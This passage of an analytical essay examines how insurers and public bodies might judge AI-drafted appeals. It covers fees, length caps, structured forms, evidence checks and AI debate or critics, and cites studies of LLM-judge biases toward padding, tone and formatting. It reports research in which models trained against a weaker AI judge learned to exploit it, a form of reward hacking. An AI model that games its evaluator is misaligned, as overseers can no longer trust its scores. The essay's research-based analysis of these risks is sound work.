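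A £49 fee would restore the old 10% threshold for a £500 claim. But a flat fee doesn't screen only for the strength of a case, because the decision to file also depends on the sum at stake. If the total cost is £50, someone with an 80% chance of winning £60 won't file, since the claim is worth only £48 on average, while someone with a 2% chance of winning £5,000 will, since that claim is worth £100. A fee of 10% of the sum claimed would reverse both decisions, but a patient who needs a £5,000 treatment would have to pay £500 before anyone read her appeal.

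Refunding the fee to people who win is fairer. The filer then forfeits the fee only if she loses, and the threshold becomes (c + F) / (B + F), where F is the fee. For a £500 claim, a refundable fee of about £54 gives the same 10% threshold as an ordinary fee of £49, and most people with strong cases get the fee back.

### What a few arguments can reveal

A cap may also make a decision-maker better informed, if the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from what a filer chooses to include. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows how this could happen in a small mathematical model.

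In an insurance version of the model, five questions bear on whether a patient's scan is justified. Each answer favours either the patient or the insurer, and the patient ought to win if at least three favour her. She knows all the answers, but the person deciding doesn't know any of them. She can't lie, and she has room to prove only two facts.

There are 32 possible patterns of answers. If the decision-maker accepts any two favourable facts, it gets wrong the ten patterns in which exactly two answers favour the patient. A better rule puts questions 1, 2 and 3 in one group and questions 4 and 5 in another, and accepts two facts only if they come from the same group. A patient with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, so she can still win. This rule gets only four patterns wrong, those in which the only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

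The improvement comes from what the patient leaves out. If she offers facts 1 and 4, she must lack facts 2, 3 and 5, because any of them would have given her a matching pair. The decision-maker can therefore tell from two facts which of the five she has.

Glazer and Rubinstein also let the other side speak, keeping the total at two arguments.

| Rule | Patterns decided wrongly, out of 32 |
|---|---|
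| The patient proves any two facts | 10 |
| The patient proves two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Each side proves one fact at the same time, best possible rule | 5 (counting a 50% chance of error as half) |
| The patient proves one fact and the insurer replies with one, best possible rule | 3 |

Under the best rule that allows a reply, the value of a reply depends on the fact it answers. For example, if the patient proves fact 1, the insurer can win only by showing that question 2 goes in its favor. Showing the same for question 3 is not enough, even though all five questions carry equal weight.

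People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. The opponent had shown that it was getting worse in Bangkok, and the students could reply with equally good evidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, perhaps because a reply about Cairo could sound like an admission that the news from Manila was bad.

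These rules would be hard to use in a real appeals process. A patient with facts 1, 2 and 4 who hasn't heard of the grouping may offer 1 and 4 and lose, while a company that files appeals every day will know which pair to send. Glazer and Rubinstein think such rules are rare in practice because people need rules they can state in ordinary language. The assumption that nobody lies is also strong for text written by an LLM.

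A cap should leave room to prove everything the rules require. In the model, the decision-maker would never make a mistake if the patient could prove three facts, so all the errors in the table result from a limit that is one fact too low. Similarly, if the plan demands evidence on four points, a limit that fits only three will produce wrongful denials or force the adjudicator to guess.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention another way to avoid mistakes with very little text. The patient lists three facts in her favour without proving them, and the insurer wins only if it can disprove one. This needs only a single proof, but the opponent must know the truth and be willing to look for that proof.

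### Whether short submissions mislead less

A length cap saves human readers time. An LLM can read 200 pages far faster than a person can, so for an AI adjudicator it matters more whether length changes the decision.

Early LLM judges had a reputation for preferring long answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue systems, LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%. Later results are more mixed. Of the five models in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three preferred answers with filler, Claude preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. More capable judges also seem less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and found that a measure of bias fell from 0.55 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the stronger ones.

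The newest models may penalize padding instead of rewarding it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one of the answers with redundant sentences. The judges, seven LLMs and eight decision models like Jev, were told to choose the better answer and ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the five LLMs from 2026 penalized it. When the clearer answer was padded, each of those five changed its verdict at least 5 percentage points more often than chance would explain. Only three of the eight decision models did so.

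Some of those changes may be sensible, because padding makes an answer less clear and the judges were meant to reward quality. The merits of an appeal, though, don't depend on how clearly it is written. If a patient's drafting software turns a sound 300-word letter into a rambling 900-word one, a new AI adjudicator may be more likely to refuse it. A length cap could protect her from this. None of these experiments used legal or insurance submissions, and adding a few sentences to a short answer is very different from filing 200 pages.

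*Judging the Judges* also compared complete answers with shortened, incomplete versions, and all five models preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. So a cap that removes filler probably does little harm, but one that removes substance can make a filer lose the case. Long arguments are also risky, since the LLMs in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) evaluated them less well than short ones. Giving the LLMs examples or asking them to reason step by step largely fixed the problem.

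There is also good evidence that stronger advocates keep an advantage under a tight length limit. Suttle and Lillis tested advocates who had only 300 words each, and the stronger one still usually won. The number of points made had only a small and mixed effect. They didn't test longer arguments, so their results don't establish whether the limit narrowed the gap between advocates.

Tone can strongly affect decisions even when length doesn't change. Lukassen and colleagues also tested answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep the length the same. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the LLMs from 2026 were susceptible too. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Either way, all of these texts would have passed a word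 limit.

A word limit can also fail to save time, because LLMs are good at compression. A person reads 500 words in about two minutes, but if an LLM packs 25 factual claims into them and each takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes 100 minutes. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman warns in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) that AI-written complaints can stress insignificant details and add inaccurate or irrelevant information. Limiting the number of separate grounds, say to five, would address these problems better than a word limit, though it needs a clear definition of a ground.

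A length cap also gives claimants an excuse for leaving out unfavourable evidence. The patient discussed earlier, whose letter omits a scan from last month that found nothing, can say she had no room for it. If the insurer can't tell whether she ran out of space or hid the scan, it can infer less from the omission. The insurer can avoid this by asking directly about earlier scans, as long as the answer doesn't count towards the word limit.

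Some bodies ask for shorter text without requiring it. Ombudsman Western Australia suggests telling complainants that their AI-written complaint is hard to understand and inviting them to explain it in their own words. This works for someone who can write but chose to use a chatbot, but much less well for the patient who dictates in Portuguese. PAS, an advisory service for English councils, has published *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, which unusually addresses the AI tools themselves. Councils can adapt the guidelines and put them on their planning websites to point the tools to the relevant parts of the local plan. If AI tools follow them, people's comments may be more relevant, and nobody loses the right to comment. However, a tool set up to flood a council with comments can ignore them.

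### A long medical history

If an insurer limits appeals to 500 words, a patient who writes her own letter might cut a detail that could decide her case. For example, an allergy to the dye used in the cheaper scan that her insurer prefers may be one detail among dozens in a history that includes three operations and two failed drug treatments.

One solution is to limit the length of the argument but not the evidence. A patient appealing to her health insurer, for example, could have 500 words to explain why her plan covers a scan, and attach her medical records as annexes. However, drafting software could easily add an annex that repeats the argument, such as a 40-page "chronology". The insurer could reduce this risk by accepting only documents created for another purpose, such as test results and clinic letters, and by asking the patient to give a page number for each fact she relies on.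 An AI adjudicator can then go straight to the page that mentions, for instance, an allergy.

Exemptions are harder to run because a request for extra words is itself a submission, and an LLM can write one for every appellant. If all 1,000 of the hypothetical insurer's weekly appellants asked for an exemption and each request took three minutes to review, the staff would spend 50 hours a week on these requests. The insurer could instead allow more words automatically when its own files show many diagnoses or previous treatments. Patients can't easily inflate those numbers, and people with complicated histories wouldn't have to ask.

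If a letter is too long, a program that stops reading at the 500th word without telling the patient might miss an allergy mentioned later. Returning the letter with an explanation and keeping the original filing date takes the insurer little effort and gives the patient a chance to shorten it.

### A filer who can't afford the fee

The £49 fee is meant to make people consider whether their case is strong enough, but someone with £20 left until payday can't afford it however strong their case is. Schmitz and colleagues warn that friction deters poor, vulnerable and less digitally literate people the most, and note that charging for a welfare application is illegal in many jurisdictions. Closing a channel can have a similar effect. When officers at the Dorset council proposed accepting official complaints only through an online form, some councillors objected.

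The usual answer is a waiver, but applying for one takes time. If proving her income takes an afternoon that she values at £40, her total cost is £41 and she still needs a chance of success above 8%, only slightly less than the 10% she would need if she could pay. An automatic waiver for anyone who already receives a means-tested benefit would remove most of this work. Poor people who don't claim benefits would still need a way to apply.

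Companies that file on behalf of others could also exploit waivers by recruiting clients who pay nothing. Changing the companies' incentives may work better. In the Netherlands, where firms filed objections to municipal property valuations for homeowners, a reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain types of requests, but homeowners could still object.

In insurance, an appeal fee paid to the insurer would also add to its profit from refusing claims. Refunding the fee after a successful appeal makes this worse in one respect, because the insurer would then keep the money only when it rejects the appeal. If insurance appeals carry a fee at all, it should go to somebody with no stake in the result, such as the body that runs external reviews.

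## Structured forms and checks against evidence

A structured form can remove most of the persuasion from a filing, while a word limit only shortens it. The decision-maker breaks the decision into separate criteria and asks the filer for one fact and one piece of evidence on each. It then verifies every fact at its source and applies the published rule to the verified facts. The filer's prose is unlikely to affect the result because nobody weighs it as a whole.

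### One appeal as a letter and as a form

Suppose a plan covers a scan on three conditions: six weeks of physiotherapy have brought no improvement, a specialist has requested the scan, and the patient has had no scan of the same area in the past three months. A patient's drafting software produces this letter:

> As a nurse and a mother of two, I have always trusted your company to do the right thing. I attended six long weeks of physiotherapy, and the pain still wakes me every night. My specialist, one of the most respected in the region, considers this scan essential. Last week I lost the feeling in my left foot. Any reader who values fairness will see that I need this scan.

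| In the letter | On the form | Source that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks of physiotherapy | Date of each session | The clinic, or the insurer's own payment records |
| Pain that wakes her every night | "Has the pain improved since the first session?" | The physiotherapist's final note |
| A respected specialist who considers the scan essential | The specialist's name, registration number and request | The specialist's office |
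| Nothing about earlier scans | "Date and result of any scan of this area in the past year" | The insurer's payment records |
| Her job and children, her trust in the company, the reader's fairness | No field | – |
| Numbness in her left foot since last week | No field | – |

The form removes the flattery, the specialist's reputation and the appeal to the reader's values, all of which resemble the sentences Hwang and colleagues added to flawed mathematics solutions. It also shows that she had a scan last month, which the letter omits. But the form leaves out her numbness, which may be the best reason to scan her again, since new numbness can mean something is pressing on a nerve.

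When LLMs write for a client, they mostly change the order and wording of facts, which a structured form discards. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model set-ups six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 scenarios. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, but all 12 moved favourable facts earlier and slanted the wording, as when a writer turns "$8,900" into "just $8,900". Each mention of a fact scored +1 if it leaned towards the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it leaned away, and the average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30.

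Giannouris and colleagues didn't test whether the slant changed anyone's decision. Their instructions to the models were also mild, and a company that sells successful appeals has more reason to leave out unfavorable facts.

### Forms, extraction and neutral rewriting

Filers can complete the form themselves. *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends such structured interfaces over fees and other new barriers. Schmitz and colleagues also expect them to help, but warn that large redesigns can take years. Smaller changes, such as a South Korean service that verifies case numbers, are possible sooner.

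A structured form still leaves room for persuasion through the choice of facts and through vague questions. A claimant can more easily give a convenient answer to "Did you complete your physiotherapy?" than to "On what dates did you attend?" The box for further comments probably leaves the most room. When Suttle and Lillis tested LLM judges on fixed facts, the choice of advocate still changed many decisions. An insurer that lets its adjudicator read the comments alongside the other fields may therefore gain little from the structured form.

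Some patients find forms hard, so an LLM can read their letters and fill in the fields instead. Extraction is cheap and fairly accurate. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract the facts from Slovak criminal judgments for about $0.0005 per judgment, though the model occasionally invented text. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), an LLM identified whether appeal courts had given custody of a child to the father. It scored 0.91 to 0.95 over four runs, compared with 0.91 for human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false findings.

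Those texts came from courts, which had no reason to mislead the extracting model, but an appeal letter may suggest a fact without stating it. "I completed the full course that my physiotherapist recommended" could refer to three weeks, and a model that has been given the six-week rule might enter six. Withholding the rule from the extracting model is safer. The insurer can also require the model to copy the passage behind each entry, and a simple program can confirm that the passage appears in the letter. This catches invented text but not misreadings, so the patient should be able to review and correct the completed fields.

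Neutral rewriting keeps all of a letter's content but removes its tone before the adjudicator reads it. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) applied this to reviews of scientific papers, rewriting each sentence as a plain factual statement of 12 to 18 words. A reviewer's request for more experiments became "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." The instructions also banned hedges. In an appeal, that ban would change "the numbness may come from a trapped nerve" to "the numbness comes from a trapped nerve," a diagnosis that no doctor has made.

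It is hard to write a rule that removes slant and keeps every fact. The prompt in *The "10th Juror"* (2026), which deals with biased wording in Dutch policy documents, requires the model to preserve all concrete facts "unless the factual wording itself is the biased framing". The model has to decide when that exception applies, so the result still depends on its judgement. *AutoJourn* (2026) reduced the bias in news text by about 92%, according to a bias detector, with only a minor drop in the similarity of the wording. But similar wording doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since deleting the single word "not" from "the pain has not improved" reverses what it means. *CLEAR* (2025) raises the concern that LLMs tend to make text more positive and could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

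Priest's rewriting experiment allows a rough estimate of the risk. If facts were altered at the rates its two AI checkers found, an insurer with 1,000 appeals a week would send its adjudicator between 33 and 117 appeals with altered facts each week.

Removing only the formatting is much safer because it changes no words, so there is little reason not to do it. In a small test in *Judging the Judges*, four of five LLM judges preferred an answer with headings, bold type and similar formatting to the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time on average.

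### Making the criteria control the decision

A list of criteria does little to improve an AI adjudicator's decisions if the adjudicator can still decide on its overall impression. In *Judging the Judges*, LLMs scored answers on five criteria and then named the better answer. Compared with a minimal prompt, this changed their agreement with human judges by between −1.0 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models didn't have to add up their scores, so they could choose the answer they had scored lower.

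A model's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria it assesses at the same time, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with LLMs, avoids this by sending each criterion to the model in a separate request. Pass-or-fail questions also help, because a single overall score requires a strong judge that can reliably combine many considerations, as *Prosa* (2026) points out. The wording of the criteria still needs testing, because LLM judges of safety can react to small changes in it, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Once the model has answered each question, ordinary software can apply the rule.

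Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, built a system for disputes over public tenders. They used it to test three LLMs on the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears these disputes. Before the Board considers an appeal's merits, it checks formal points, such as whether the appeal arrived on time and the appellant paid the right fee. In the system, an LLM extracted the dates, payments and other details, and ordinary code then calculated the deadline and assembled the formal part of the judgment from fixed sentences.

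On 101 test cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy in extracting yes-or-no details and 98.1% for dates, amounts and other details. But each case needs 16 details. Given the accuracy for each one, and if errors are independent, GPT-4.1 would get all 16 right in about 76% of cases. Some details were also easy to guess. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that labeled every appeal as on time would have been 96% accurate.

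The models did far worse when they had to apply the law to a dispute and write the judgment. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and the official examiners gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude Sonnet 4, and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model. For substance alone, the models scored 30, 23 and 5 out of 90, all below 40%. None earned a point for its use of legal provisions, and some of the articles they cited don't exist.

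Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and a correct legal analysis and had it mark the same judgments. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions. The criteria did not help because GPT-4o apparently accepted the citations without checking them. Looking up each article in a database would have exposed the invented ones.

These results are dated, because developers have since released much stronger models that would very probably do better on the written judgment. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the exam with current models, so it is unclear how much the gap between extracting facts and weighing them has narrowed.

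When the exam case didn't mention a formal requirement, such as a power of attorney, the system assumed that the appellant had met it. That is reasonable in an exam, where the examiners mention the problems they want candidates to find, but in a real appeal it would reward filers for leaving things out, whichever model the system used. Karp and colleagues used a better rule for the disputed allegations. If crucial facts were missing, the system labelled an allegation "undecidable", which in a real case would normally lead to a request for more information instead of a refusal.

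### Choosing which fact to check

Some checks take a quick database search, but others take a call to a clinic. An insurer that can make only one call per appeal has to choose which fact to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analysed this problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. Unlike in their earlier model, the filer can lie, but the decision-maker can find out the truth about one of two facts.

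Suppose the case for a scan depends on two test results, each scored from 0 to 100, with all combinations of scores equally common. The scan is justified if the scores add up to at least 100. If the insurer always checks only the first result and pays when it is 50 or more, it decides 25% of cases wrongly. Half of these errors are wrongful denials of patients whose second result was strong enough to make up for the first.

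Errors fall to about 17% if the patient chooses which result the insurer checks and that result must be at least 67. The threshold must rise because she will choose the better one. If her better score is only 50, her total can't exceed 100, so she almost certainly doesn't qualify. Choosing the result by coin toss after she has reported both would raise errors back to 25%.

Choosing which fact to check by coin toss works better when the facts matter only in combination. Suppose a plan pays for an expensive drug only after two different drugs have failed. There are ten possible drugs, and every combination of first and second drug is equally common. The insurer cannot tell from the pharmacy record for one drug whether the other was different. But if patients have to name both drugs first, anyone who took the same drug twice must lie about one of them to qualify, and checking one at random catches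 the lie half the time. The insurer is then wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a coin toss.

With two facts, the insurer can always keep its error rate to a third or less. If it refuses everyone, it gets every justified case wrong. If it checks one of the reported facts at random, honest patients with justified cases always pass, and at most half of the unjustified cases get through. When a third of the cases are justified, both policies have an error rate of at most one third. At any other share, one of them has an error rate below a third.

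If strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on another, the patient should choose what to prove, and the insurer should require strong proof. If the claim depends on how two facts relate, the patient should commit to both before the insurer picks one at random to check.

The scan rule in the letter example is different again, because every condition has to hold. In the two-fact model, a fixed check and a random check then make the same number of errors if both kinds of false claim are equally common. In practice, a fixed check would probably do worse, because companies that file appeals every day would learn which facts nobody verifies. A single random check also misses more false claims as the number of required facts grows. If an appeal depends on four facts and one is false, the check misses the false one 75% of the time. The model has no penalty for lying, and adding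 one would make random checks a stronger deterrent.

### Forged evidence

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a check always reveals the truth, but a real check may find only a forged document. Brazil's social security agency, INSS, grants some sickness benefits on documents alone through its Atestmed service. According to INSS's *Atestmed passo a passo*, the doctor's certificate must include the patient's full name, the date, the estimated rest period, information about the illness, and the doctor's signature, stamp and registration number.

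All those fields are easy to fake. Proscholdt (2026), in *Máfia da falta ao trabalho*, reports that sellers advertise false certificates online from 29 reais (a few US dollars), and that one case involved a cardiologist's name. INSS looks for signs of forgery in the document itself to catch AI-generated certificates. This may become harder as image tools improve, but asking the doctor works however convincing the document looks.

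| Check | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| All required fields are present | Careless fakes | Any complete fake |
| The registration number matches the doctor's name | Invented doctors | Fakes in a real doctor's name |
| The doctor confirms issuing the certificate | Fakes in a real doctor's name | False certificates from a dishonest doctor |
| Another doctor examines the patient | Many invented illnesses | Invented symptoms that an examination can't disprove |

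INSS checks more than whether the fields are complete. A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reported that the agency's software would check the doctor's name, signature and registration number, as well as the address the file came from. The agency also compares certificates with one another and with data on where doctors work. Jornal do Tocantins reported that it found different signatures under the same doctor's name, which could not have been detected by checking a single certificate.

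Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine tried to make it routine to confirm certificates with their issuers, through a national validation platform. A federal court suspended the resolution behind the platform in 2024. The council defended the resolution in a public statement and said it would appeal (CFM, 2024). An opinion article in Congresso em Foco supported fighting fraud but argued that a compulsory platform would give the council a monopoly and endanger workers' privacy. Confirmation also fails when the issuer is part of the fraud. *Falsa Moléstia* (Mazzoco, 2026) reports on an operation against a doctor accused of issuing false certificates.

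A genuine certificate can also be wrong about how ill someone is. ANMP (2025), the association of the federal doctors who examine claimants, argues that checking documents for form means presuming their contents are true. Its members have a professional interest in more examinations, but the argument is sound.

Stricter checks also harm honest claimants, though. In 2023, INSS rejected 46% of more than 1.6 million Atestmed requests for not meeting its rules, A Gazeta do Acre reported. Some of those claimants were presumably ill but had a certificate with a missing date or an unreadable stamp. In June 2025, the government cut the longest benefit available on documents alone from 180 days to 30. Officials warned that the queue for examinations would grow to 3.6 million by the end of the year, according to O Popular, and the government softened the change. The limit is now 90 days, and *Atestmed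 prorrogado por 1 ano* (Amorim, 2026) reports that it will stay there for another year.

A health insurer can often check a claim without documents from the patient. If it paid for her physiotherapy, its own records already show the dates, and the clinic can send the treatment notes directly. This reduces the opportunity for forgery and saves the patient work.

### Scoring bids against published criteria

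Public buyers have long used structured scoring for bids, mostly with human evaluators. The EU's main procurement directive, 2014/24/EU, requires them to publish their award criteria, along with specifications that let them verify bidders' claims. Procurement is therefore the best-established example of criterion-based decisions, and it also shows how persuasion still influences such decisions.

Suppose a buyer gives 50 points for price, 20 for delivery time and 30 for a written description of how the firm will do the work. The lowest bid gets all 50 price points, and every other bid gets 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Firm A bids £1 million and Firm B bids £1.04 million. Both offer the same delivery time and would do equally good work.

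| | Price | Delivery | Description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50.0 | 20 | 21 (7 out of 10) | 91.0 |
| Firm B, equally good description | 48.1 | 20 | 21 (7 out of 10) | 89.1 |
| Firm B, more persuasive description | 48.1 | 20 | 24 (8 out of 10) | 92.1 |

If Firm B gets one extra mark out of ten for the description, it wins and the buyer pays £40,000 more for the same work. An AI evaluator could plausibly produce a one-mark difference. When Pagan and colleagues showed their evaluators only the cover letters, scores for the most and least favoured AI writers differed by about one point on a ten-point scale.

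The buyer could replace part of the description with facts it can confirm, such as completed projects and the contact details of past clients. Promises can't be checked in advance, but the buyer can write them into the contract. "We respond rapidly to faults" then becomes "an engineer arrives within four hours, or the firm pays £500", which gives firms a reason not to promise what they can't deliver. Some qualities, such as the design of a building, still need an evaluator's judgement. The buyer can give the written section on those qualities fewer points, so that small differences in style are less likely to outweigh price.

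### A justified claim that the form doesn't cover

The patient with the numb foot completes the form. She had a scan a month ago, the rule excludes a second scan within three months, and the software refuses her appeal. The insurer has verified that every entry is accurate, but the refusal is still wrong because the earlier scan can't explain a symptom that began last week.

She needs a way to ask for an exception. On a separate page, she would name the requirement she can't meet, explain why its purpose doesn't apply to her, and attach evidence. The three-month rule presumably exists so that the insurer doesn't pay twice for the same information, and a doctor's note from this week can show that her condition has changed. If the insurer refuses, it should have to explain why the rule's purpose still applies.

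An exception page lets persuasive writing influence decisions again, and everyone may request an exception, as can happen with exemptions from a word limit. Suppose that 20 of the insurer's 400 justified appeals each week don't fit the form. Without exceptions, the insurer wrongly denies all 20. If everyone with an unjustified appeal also asks for an exception and 5% of them succeed, it wrongly grants 30 appeals. Requiring a recent record from the patient's doctor might cut that success rate to 1%, which would reduce the wrongful grants to six. Staff may have to decide the requests that remain unclear.

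The insurer should also count how often it accepts each reason. If several patients a week report new symptoms since their last scan, it can add a question about this to the form, so that later patients in the same position won't need an exception.

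## Opposing submissions and repeated readings

On the exception page, the patient with the numb foot can explain why the three-month rule shouldn't apply to her, but so can a patient whose drafting software has invented a new symptom. Before deciding, the insurer can test either argument by letting an opponent answer it, or by having AI adjudicators read it several times under changed conditions. An opponent can supply facts that the filer left out, while repeated readings add no facts but can show that a decision depends on the order or wording of the text.

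### The case for an opponent

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge picks the winner. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The proposal relies on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Opposing submissions work in an appeal only if the opponent wants to find flaws, the adjudicator can recognise a good rebuttal, and the two sides are roughly equal in skill. Suppose a letter leaves out last month's scan. An opponent who gains from a refusal will search the payment records and find it. The adjudicator must then look up the scan, because the opponent may be mistaken or lying. If the scan doesn't matter because the numbness is new, the patient's side must be able to explain that. Otherwise a true but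 irrelevant objection could defeat a justified appeal.

### What the debate experiments found

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. An insurance appeal closely resembles consultancy. In early 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave AI debaters an article that the judges couldn't read. The judges answered questions about it more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single advocate.

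Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Each question had two possible answers, and the single advocate argued for the wrong one half the time. Debate again beat the single advocate, but did much less well against a judge that answered alone. On questions about an article the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, yet every judge did better still by reading the article itself. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate brought little or no benefit, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse after hearing them. An insurer should therefore give its AI adjudicator the medical record before paying for a debate about its contents.

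Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, judges were about as likely to believe the advocate when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones.

That drawback may be avoidable if the opponent is free to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defend its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judges accepted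 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An opponent can therefore lead a careless adjudicator to check even less. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an insurer could easily test whether the critic in its own system is better than the adjudicator at spotting errors, and whether the adjudicator verifies the critic's claims.

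The most recent large experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), compared people with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Across five experiments, 507 people took part, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the correct statement before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table had no beliefs planted in their instructions.

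| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48%* |

*\* Statistically significant change.*

People who heard a single advocate went from 51% to 49%. Debate clearly did better, but 58% is still not far above chance, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 on which they held strong views.

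The AI judges answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could easily do more harm than good. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, was right 72% of the time on its own, but its accuracy fell to chance after a debate between two fluent advocates. Newer models may do better with debates, but GPT-5.2 is the only AI judge in the table that improved significantly.

An opponent may be more useful against filers who learn from experience. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a paper from August 2026, trained an LLM on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved of its answer. A model trained this way gradually learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, but adding a critic reduced this exploitation. A company that sends thousands of appeals and keeps the phrases that win is running a slow version of the same training, so a critic might protect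 the insurer in a similar way. However, according to the paper, a critic trained without constraints may also learn to exploit the judge.

### An opponent for the insurance appeal

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when a person argued unopposed for one answer in an earlier experiment, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. Many of Suttle and Lillis's LLM judges were also swayed by one-sided arguments. The insurer could appoint an AI to argue against each appeal, but the three premises hold only partly here.

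The insurer has an incentive to find flaws because it saves money on every refusal, but the same incentive rewards raising weak objections and never conceding. The adjudicator may not recognise a good rebuttal. It also belongs to the insurer, and its designers might not notice, or might not mind, if it accepted the opponent's objections without checking them. The premise about skill is probably the weakest, because the insurer can improve its AI opponent on thousands of appeals and give it the full claims history, whereas the patient has a $40 letter and may have no chance to reply.

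Suppose, as an invented example, that an adjudicator receives 400 justified and 600 unjustified appeals each week, and grants 90% of the justified ones and 30% of the unjustified ones. Adding an AI that argues against each appeal lowers these rates to 85% and 15%. Each week, the adjudicator then grants 90 fewer unjustified appeals but also 20 fewer justified ones.

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | All errors | Appeals the insurer pays for |
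|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 40 | 180 | 220 | 540 |
| AI opponent | 60 | 90 | 150 | 430 |

The adjudicator is now more accurate overall, but 20 more patients a week lose a justified appeal. The insurer saves money on those appeals as well as on the 90 unjustified ones it no longer grants. It could truthfully advertise the improved accuracy, and if it measured only the total number of errors, it would consider the change a success.

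There is also a technical reason not to order an AI to oppose every appeal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, meaning the position they take when asked directly. An AI opponent might therefore argue less persuasively against appeals it would grant than against those it would reject. LLMs are often sceptical of justified claims that look unlikely, so a patient with a rare disease could face the most persuasive opposition.

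A critic like the one Elasky and colleagues used seems better than an advocate for refusal, because it could report that it found no flaw and would have to give a page number for each objection. It should also examine the insurer's original refusal, which is a one-sided argument too. If the insurer overlooked the physiotherapy records, the critic ought to find that as readily as it finds a missing scan. Ideally, a body with no stake in the outcome, such as the one that runs external reviews, would choose and test the critic.

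The patient also needs to see any new objection and answer it before the decision. More rounds of argument hardly helped in the experiments. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. But in most of those experiments the judge had the same information as the debaters, and in the rest the debaters could quote the hidden article in their first round. The patient may learn what is disputed only when she reads the objection, and only she can tell the insurer that her foot went numb last week. One reply would be enough to add such facts, and if she doesn't send one, the insurer shouldn't treat the objection as proved.

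An AI critic with this design would probably help. But if it only argues for the insurer and the patient never sees its arguments, it further strengthens a decision-maker that is already both judge and party.

### Reading the same case several times

Repeated readings don't need an opponent, which makes them easier to add to a one-sided appeal. The insurer could use this procedure:

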